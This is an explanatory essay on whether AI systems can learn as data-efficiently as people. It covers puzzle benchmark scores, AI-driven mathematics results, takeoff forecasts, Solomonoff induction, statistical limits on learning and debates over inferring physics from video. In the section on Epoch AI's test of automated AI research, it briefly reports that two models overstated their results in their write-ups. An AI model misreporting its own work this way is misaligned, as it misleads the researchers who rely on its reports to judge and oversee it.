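By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. If a model finished every level with the same relative efficiency, a score of 70.3% would mean it took about 19% more actions than the human baseline, and 79% would mean about 13% more.

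A model's score can depend heavily on its setup. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness, extra software that manages a model's memory and tools. On another game, the same harness left its score at 0%. The foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard because they can reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. Astra's 100% shows that a current model can match people's efficiency in these games with suitable support, but 70.3% is the fairer measure of how it performs without that support.

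### What the puzzle scores measure

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with learning efficiency, and expected the new scores to allow the first formal comparison of people and AI on this measure. The test measures only how efficiently a player learns within a session, so it doesn't count prior learning. This treats both sides alike, since the human players bring decades of experience and the models bring training on trillions of tokens of text.

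The test also counts only a model's actions in the game, not its internal computation, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. A model can evaluate thousands of possible moves before making one, so a high score may reflect a large amount of computing. This is still data efficiency, but it doesn't show whether a developer could afford to have a model learn everything this way.

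Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs of this with its earlier puzzles, when Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly although the instructions had never mentioned it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, until few real puzzles are unfamiliar. To prevent this, the foundation made its private games deliberately different from the public ones, but a model that has practised on enough invented games may still have an advantage.

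If that explains much of the rise from under 1%, the models reached human efficiency on the test partly by training on a large amount of data. The result would then be weaker evidence of a better learning method, and it would still be unclear how well the models learn things unlike anything in their training.

The scores therefore meet one standard of human efficiency but don't test others. A model that learns a puzzle in eight minutes' worth of moves hasn't shown that it can learn a trade from a normal apprenticeship, or language from a child's experience.

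### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that machines can become superhuman while still learning inefficiently. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before the post, during a wave of results from AI. The previous record was four in a year.

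Much of this came from one release on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven.

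The results also include difficult proofs. OpenAI's system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well computers can find approximate answers to hard optimization problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A machine that only combined familiar techniques would be unlikely to get that reaction. Djbinder also found that counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching through many cases, made up a smaller share of AI's results than of people's.

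These models were trained on far more text than any mathematician reads. A mathematician who reads twenty papers a week for forty years, each 20,000 tokens long, reads about 800 million tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has about 25,000 times as much, though most of it isn't mathematics. If efficiency is measured by total data, superhuman ability at solving open problems has arrived while efficiency is still far below the human level, as the ordering version predicts.

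The order is less clear if efficiency means learning within a session. The mathematical results and the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 both came in the second half of 2026, from closely related generations of models. Learning quickly within a session may have helped with the mathematics, because a model that attempts an open problem has to keep track of what it has tried and learn from the failures, much as it does in an unfamiliar game.

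The results also do not show how much of the success came from extra data. The model could attempt 4,000 research problems, more than any mathematician could in a lifetime, and work on many at once. Speed and the number of attempts can explain much of how many problems it solved. They do not explain as well how it found a proof that specialists had looked for without success, although it might also have tried many more approaches than they had.

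Mathematics is also unusually suitable for machines. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models can automate work in any field where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback on their answers. Mathematics has centuries of written proofs, and a computer can check proofs written in a suitable formal language. The results are much weaker evidence about fields with slow feedback, like education or politics.

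### Forecasts of when efficiency will arrive

*AI 2027*, a prominent forecast from the AI Futures Project, assumes that AI will take over much of AI research before it learns as efficiently as people do. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland says the scenario goes from AIs that can write all the code for AI research to superintelligence in about a year. He also says the scenario's date was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, but that the estimate had moved later by the time they published.

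In an online discussion, a reader questioned the scenario's order of events. The scenario says that the best AI in October 2027 is still about 4,000 times less *compute*-efficient than the brain, which the reader had taken to mean data efficiency. An author replied that the team had considered using data efficiency but had trouble defining it. In the scenario, the AIs start 2027 about as data-efficient as the models of early 2025 and become more data-efficient than people by the end of the year.

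The reader had imagined that AIs would stay data-inefficient for a long time. People would be valuable for unusual, one-off problems, and repair technicians would be especially valuable. Companies would redesign buildings to avoid surprises so that robots could work in them, as Amazon does with its warehouses. The author answered that these changes wouldn't have time to happen if efficiency improved within a year. The reader then said the main disagreement was over whether data-inefficient AIs could design data-efficient successors, and was inclined to bet that they couldn't.

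In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) consider a similar obstacle, the gap between a superhuman programmer and a superhuman AI researcher. They give a 30% chance that closing it is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. For example, research might require data-efficient learning even though programming doesn't. If so, the ordering version would hold for programming but fail for research, because machines would have to become data-efficient before they could match the best researchers.

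They guess that people working without AI would need about five years to solve such a problem, with a range of 2 to 15. As a precedent, they say game-playing AI took about a decade to go from AlphaGo to EfficientZero. The main papers on the two systems appeared only five years apart, in 2016 and 2021, which suggests faster progress. But EfficientZero was designed for games, and a general learner may be much harder to build.

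Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the AIs to shorten this time. They estimate that superhuman programmers would make AI software progress five times as fast, and superhuman researchers would make it 25 times as fast. Five years of human work would then take between about ten weeks and a year. This assumes that the AIs can help solve the problem that limits them. Faster programming helps less if the solution requires a new idea about learning.

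In its September 2026 essay, Forethought also expects AIs to match human researchers before they learn as efficiently from data as people do, because AIs' abilities are uneven. It thinks people and AIs working together might then make progress ten times as fast as either could alone, because their strengths differ.

It expects training to become roughly as data-efficient as human learning only late in the resulting explosion of progress. Until then, each important new technique brings a paradigm tax, because AIs have little written material to learn it from. Forethought describes four ways in which AIs could eventually reach human efficiency:

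- They could find better methods for training a model from scratch.
- They could extend in-context learning, perhaps by letting a model keep a record of its internal states instead of only words.
- They could produce useful synthetic data or simulations from a small number of real examples.
- They could search for an entirely different approach to machine learning.

Forethought isn't sure that the first would be enough. It thinks some combination would probably work, because the human brain proves that such efficiency is possible and companies would have a strong incentive to achieve it. That is a good reason to expect success eventually, but it doesn't indicate how long success would take, since AI researchers have had the brain as an example throughout the field's history.

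### Can inefficient AIs find a better way to learn?

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) comes close to testing the reader's doubt about *AI 2027*. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had never seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

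This counts against the idea that models from mid-2026 could have solved data efficiency by themselves. They could do the programming, but their ideas fell well short of what human researchers had found. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one. Epoch would need a newer human method, unknown to the models, to repeat the test fairly.

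A low success rate may matter less than it seems. OpenAI's mathematical model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it attempted, yet the result was still remarkable. Similarly, a company could have thousands of copies of a model try different training methods and keep the best one. But small experiments often don't reliably show which method will work at full scale, and full-scale tests are expensive, so a company can't check training methods as cheaply as it can check proofs.

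AI already appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data from the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely.

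At twice the usual speed, a problem that would take people five years would take two and a half years. That is much longer than the year or less that Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply, although their larger speed-ups apply to more capable AIs than Anthropic had in October.

It is also uncertain whether this faster progress includes better data efficiency. METR measured how well models perform tasks, which developers can improve by adding data or compute as well as by improving how models learn. Forethought says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language-model training has increased, even though models have become far more capable. Anthropic's models could therefore improve twice as fast without learning any more from each example.

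## How efficient a learner can be

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AIs become more data-efficient than people by the end of 2027. Nobody knows how data-efficient a machine could become, but some limits apply to every learner, however intelligent.

### Telling two coins apart

Suppose an observer knows that a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time and wants to find out which, with a 5% chance of error in each case. The order of the flips carries no information, so the best method is to count the heads and check whether their share is above or below 50.5%.

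After n flips, the share of heads varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Chance pushes it more than 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction only 5% of the time, so the observer needs

1.645 × 0.5/√n = 0.005

which gives about 27,000 flips. If d is the difference between the two probabilities, the same calculation gives

n ≈ (1.645/d)² ≈ 2.7/d²

| Difference between the coins | Flips needed |
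|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 270 |
| 1 point | 27,000 |
| 0.1 points | 2.7 million |

An observer who can stop as soon as the evidence is clear needs about half as many flips on average, but the number still grows as 1/d². *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin* (2020) notes that this scaling applies to any algorithm, including one that decides partly at random when to stop. A short proof in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains why. Whichever results the observer treats as a sign of bias, their probabilities under the two coins differ by at most 2d√n after n flips. Halving d therefore means quadrupling n to keep the same gap.

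*Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) extends the rule to any two hypotheses. The number of observations needed to tell them apart depends on how much their probability distributions differ. A fair coin and a two-headed coin differ so much that five flips are enough, because a fair coin lands heads five times in a row only 3% of the time.

A learner can therefore use less data by finding something else to observe on which the hypotheses differ more. With the same error rates, testing whether a drug reduces deaths from 10% to 9% takes about 18,600 patients in each of two groups. If a blood test responded strongly to the drug and reliably predicted survival, researchers might need far fewer patients.

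In the coin example, a competent statistician already reaches the limit, so a machine can do better only with more flips. This favours the supply version, but the gains are modest. With 100,000 times as many flips, a machine could detect a difference about 316 times smaller.

### Solomonoff induction

The observer of the coin has only two hypotheses to choose between. Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method in 1964 for a learner that has to consider every hypothesis a computer can express. In outline, Solomonoff induction works as follows:

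1. Write everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. List every program that could predict the next digit from the earlier ones, either with certainty or as a probability.
3. Give a program that is L digits long a starting weight of 1/2^L, so that each extra digit of length halves the weight.
4. After each new observation, multiply every program's weight by the probability it gave to that observation.
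5. Predict the next digit by averaging the programs' predictions according to their weights.

Suppose a program K digits long produces the data exactly. The program starts with at least 1/2^K of the total weight and loses none of it, because it is never wrong. Whenever the average prediction gives the actual next digit a probability of one half or less, the total weight falls by at least half, so the correct program's share at least doubles. That share can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most K times, however long the data continues.

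For a source that involves chance, we can compare the predicted probability of each digit with its true probability and add up the squared differences. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result that the expected total over an endless sequence is less than

½ × ln 2 × K ≈ 0.35 × K

Here K, the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the bound as ln 2 × K, twice as large, because it counts the error on both possible digits. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed constant.

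If K is 1,000, the total stays below 347. The expected number of predictions that are wrong by 10 percentage points or more is then at most about 35,000, even if the predictions continue forever.

The limit for coins still applies to the method. Mistaking a 51% coin for a fair one adds only 0.0001 to the total per flip, or 2.7 over 27,000 flips, so a learner can predict very well without knowing which of two similar theories is true.

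### How much room there is above people

The theory also bounds the ideal predictor's loss. Averaged over D tokens, its expected loss exceeds that of one that uses the true probabilities by at most K × ln 2/D, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source of human text. Over a person's 200 million tokens, this excess is at most 0.035 if K is 10 million, and at most 0.35 if K is 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law gives an ordinary language model an excess of 1.77 after the same amount of text.

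Nobody knows how long the program would have to be. If it is longer than about 500 million bits, or 64 megabytes, the bound doesn't guarantee that the ideal predictor would do better than the ordinary model. The calculation allows for learners far more efficient than today's models, but it doesn't show how close people are to the limit.

No learner can learn arbitrary facts from less data than it takes to specify them. Chernov and colleagues point out that a learner can gain at most one bit of information about its environment from each binary digit it receives. A million random ten-digit phone numbers contain about 33 million bits, so a learner would need at least that much data to know them all. Much of law, medicine and history consists of facts that a learner couldn't work out from general principles, so even a very efficient machine would need a lot of text to gain superhuman breadth.

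However, a single observation can contain many bits. In one of Chernov and colleagues' examples, a source shows the same colour image forever. Describing the image may take 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's original bound allows millions of errors. Their refined bound accounts for what the learner has already seen, so it allows only a handful of errors after the first image. This resembles the difference between total and marginal efficiency.

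### Why nobody can build the ideal learner

Solomonoff induction works only because it favours short programs. There are infinitely many programs, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. If a learner instead treats every string of a given length as equally likely, it cannot use the past to predict the future. After a thousand years of blue skies, for example, it would still expect a green sky tomorrow as readily as a blue one (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*).

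No computer can carry out the method exactly. Some programs run for a very long time before they produce their next digit, and others run forever without producing one. No general procedure can tell these cases apart, so a learner can never be sure it has finished adding up the weights. It can get closer to the exact answer by running more programs for longer, but there are about 10^30 programs of just 100 binary digits. Performing a single operation for each would take a thousand times the compute of a leading training run, which uses 10^27 operations.

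The bound also limits only the total error, so it doesn't guarantee a good prediction at any particular moment. A source might produce a million zeros and then switch to ones. The ideal learner would probably fail to predict the switch, and that could be the only prediction that mattered.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s are a common reason for doubting that any general-purpose learner is possible. Suppose a test has three yes-or-no questions and a learner has seen the answers to two of them. Two of the eight possible answer keys match those answers, one with "yes" for the third question and one with "no". If all eight keys are equally likely, every learner has a 50% chance of getting that question right.

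Lattimore and Hutter prove the same result for any number of questions. If each question has m possible answers, every learner gets an average of (m − 1)/m of the unseen questions wrong when all possible problems are weighted equally. The theorem therefore implies that no learner can do better than others on this average, and that every learner needs assumptions.

The no-free-lunch theorem allows for a machine that learns better than people on every problem that actually occurs. The theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, and nearly all of those are noise, with no pattern to find. Fewer than one binary string in 500, for example, has a description at least ten digits shorter than the string. The data people care about is much more regular.

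Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that neural networks favour regular data even outside the field they were designed for. They formatted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no visual structure. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences, even before training.

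Another version of the theorem says that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. This applies to people as much as to machines. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that many learning algorithms take a set of assumptions as input, along with the data. We can reasonably expect such an algorithm to do as well as possible given those assumptions, but not to learn without them.

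To learn more efficiently than people, a learner therefore needs assumptions that fit the world better than theirs do. Human assumptions may leave little room for improvement in everyday language, which people created and every generation of children has had to learn, but they may leave more in quantum physics, where human intuition is a poor guide.

### Physics from three frames of video

In the 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people are nowhere near the limit of how efficiently a learner can use data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, sending one binary digit a second. After about a month and a half, the 4.2 million digits form a kind of picture, and another picture arrives every ten years. By the third, physicists have an incomplete but good theory of the senders' universe, which has different dimensions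 from ours, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit, because one new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is too high to refute the claim. A few million independent bits could in principle single out one possibility even if the number of possibilities had over a million digits, and the equations of physics take far fewer than a million bits to write down.

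In 2023, the computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the frames contain the wrong information. titotal accepts that a superintelligence could quickly work out that the apple is a solid object moving through three-dimensional space, and then that it accelerates. After that, each new frame adds less, because it mostly repeats earlier ones.

Many theories fit a video of a falling apple. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or things could speed up unless something stops them. Newton's theory requires an object outside the picture with around 10^25 times the mass of the apple. Even a video of two falling apples wouldn't show that masses attract each other. At half a metre apart, their attraction would move each apple by only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would push them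 several billion times harder.

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers relied on a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and on the slight bending of starlight near the sun during an eclipse. titotal also reveals that software using neither theory of gravity generated the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass, so any reasoner that confidently inferred relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

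Yudkowsky's claim is true in a weak sense, since Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before it sees the first frame. But titotal shows that the video can't move relativity ahead of its rivals. When two theories predict the same pixels, each frame multiplies their weights by the same factor, so they keep the order the prior gave them. This corresponds to d = 0 in the coin example, where no number of flips is enough to tell the two hypotheses apart.

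Yudkowsky's defenders could answer that a reasoner comfortable with curved geometry might find Einstein's theory simpler than Newton's, and so prefer it from the start. That is possible, but a complete explanation of the video must also describe the camera, the light and the apple. A rule that things fall with constant acceleration also explains the frames, without a planet or curved space.

titotal's reply leaves Yudkowsky's broader point standing, that people learn much less from their observations than they could. It adds that some knowledge requires an experiment. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. More intelligence might have suggested the experiment sooner, but someone would still have had to perform it.

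### Small tests of the idea

A contest inspired by Yudkowsky's story tested how much people can infer from unexplained data. The organizer published a file of binary digits and gave readers two weeks to work out what had produced it. According to *Alien message contest solution*, they found the full answer in two days. The file was produced by a simple rule that repeatedly took numbers from the front of a queue and added new ones to the back.

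The organizer counted this as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle was too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file contained everything the system had done. A webcam records a small part of a much larger system, so many more explanations fit its pictures.

AI systems have had some success when they can choose their own experiments. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA built five virtual worlds, each with around five rules that differ from those on Earth. Language models could experiment with virtual instruments for up to 24 hours before submitting a theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, but neither it nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five in physics, ecology or genetics.

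These figures are the best of three attempts, and ARIA didn't deduct points for false rules. Stronger models have appeared since. The results show that a model can discover laws it couldn't have read about, but they don't measure data efficiency, because ARIA compared the models' running times rather than the number of experiments they needed.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every day and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about 1,000-fold, which takes ten days. Measurements 100,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 17 days.

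A 27-day forecast would be superhuman if the best people could manage only ten days, but the gain is tiny for such an improvement in measurement. Old records help a learner discover how the atmosphere works, but they can't replace precise measurements of its current state, because even perfect knowledge of the rules doesn't reveal exactly where every parcel of air is today.

A learner can still discover regularities in a chaotic system. A machine could learn very accurately how often storms hit a coast each winter, yet be unable to predict whether one will hit on a particular day next year. The limit therefore matters most for tasks that depend on predicting individual events far in advance.

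### When assumptions are wrong

The assumptions that make a learner efficient can mislead it if they are wrong. Suppose the observer of the coin starts out 1,000 to 1 confident that it is fair, but it actually lands heads 51% of the time. Each flip shifts the odds towards the truth by a factor of about 1.0002 on average, so the observer needs around 35,000 flips to consider a 51% chance of heads as likely as a fair coin.

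In this example, a prior works like the fixed head start described earlier, except that a wrong prior puts the learner behind. With 100,000 times as much data, a delay of 35,000 flips might hardly matter. But if the observer had given bias a probability of exactly zero, no amount of data would have corrected the mistake.

Badly chosen examples can mislead even a sensible learner. Lattimore and Hutter imagine one that always picks the simplest rule consistent with what it has seen. It has to label the 16 four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If it sees only the first eight strings, which are all labeled 0, it will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. Random guessing would get about four of those eight right.

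A learner that sees a random selection of examples will very likely find the correct rule. A developer can reduce the risk of it learning a wrong one by choosing varied examples, but this is difficult when only a few exist. An efficient learner is also more prone to this mistake, because it draws conclusions before seeing many cases that could contradict them.

### Generalizing and memorizing

Another drawback may be that a learner that generalizes well from a little data can't memorize much. This conjecture comes from the writer Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the proposal described earlier for huge networks that learn in large steps.

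Gwern observes that people and language models have opposite strengths. GPT-3 could memorize whole pages after training on them once, which hardly anyone can do from a single reading. People forget most of their early childhood, yet they generalize more reliably and make fewer baffling mistakes. Gwern also discusses people with extraordinary memories, including Kim Peek, who memorized books as a toddler but couldn't explain many common proverbs, and Solomon Shereshevsky, who could remember exactly how a face had looked but had trouble recognizing it when it changed. These are rare cases, and Peek's brain was unusual in other ways, so they are weak evidence about learning in general.

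The proposed mechanism draws on an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, a small network memorized the answers to a set of arithmetic problems and failed on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes switched to a method that solved both the old problems and the new ones. Gwern suggests that memorizing requires many precisely set weights, which large training steps keep disturbing, whereas a general method can still work after them.

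Gwern expects a network trained this way to need many sequential training steps and to have difficulty absorbing large amounts of information. If human efficiency depends on learning like this, a machine that achieved it might lose the ability to use the bulk data the supply version relies on. If the machine could absorb at most ten times a person's data, its effective experience would stop at X = 10, even with 100,000 times as much data available.

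Developers could still train a separate copy for each occupation, and the copies, like people, could look facts up instead of memorizing them. Together they would be more like a large staff of gifted specialists than a single machine with superhuman breadth.

Gwern suggests that developers could avoid the problem by waiting until the network has found a general solution, removing the weights it doesn't need, and then training the smaller network on as much data as they like. It might then combine human-like generalization with a machine's memory. Nobody has shown that this works for a large language model, and the extra training could damage the general solution the way catastrophic forgetting damages older skills.

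There is also reason to doubt that the trade-off exists. Gwern notes that language models memorize more as they grow, while Goldblum and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias toward simple patterns. At least in those models, then, the two tendencies increased together. Gwern also acknowledges research in which better memorization seems to help people generalize.

Learning does not inherently require this trade-off either. Solomonoff induction uses every observation and still generalizes extremely well, although it needs unlimited computation. If efficient learners have to forget, it must be because of their limited resources or the way they learn, and engineers may be able to change both.
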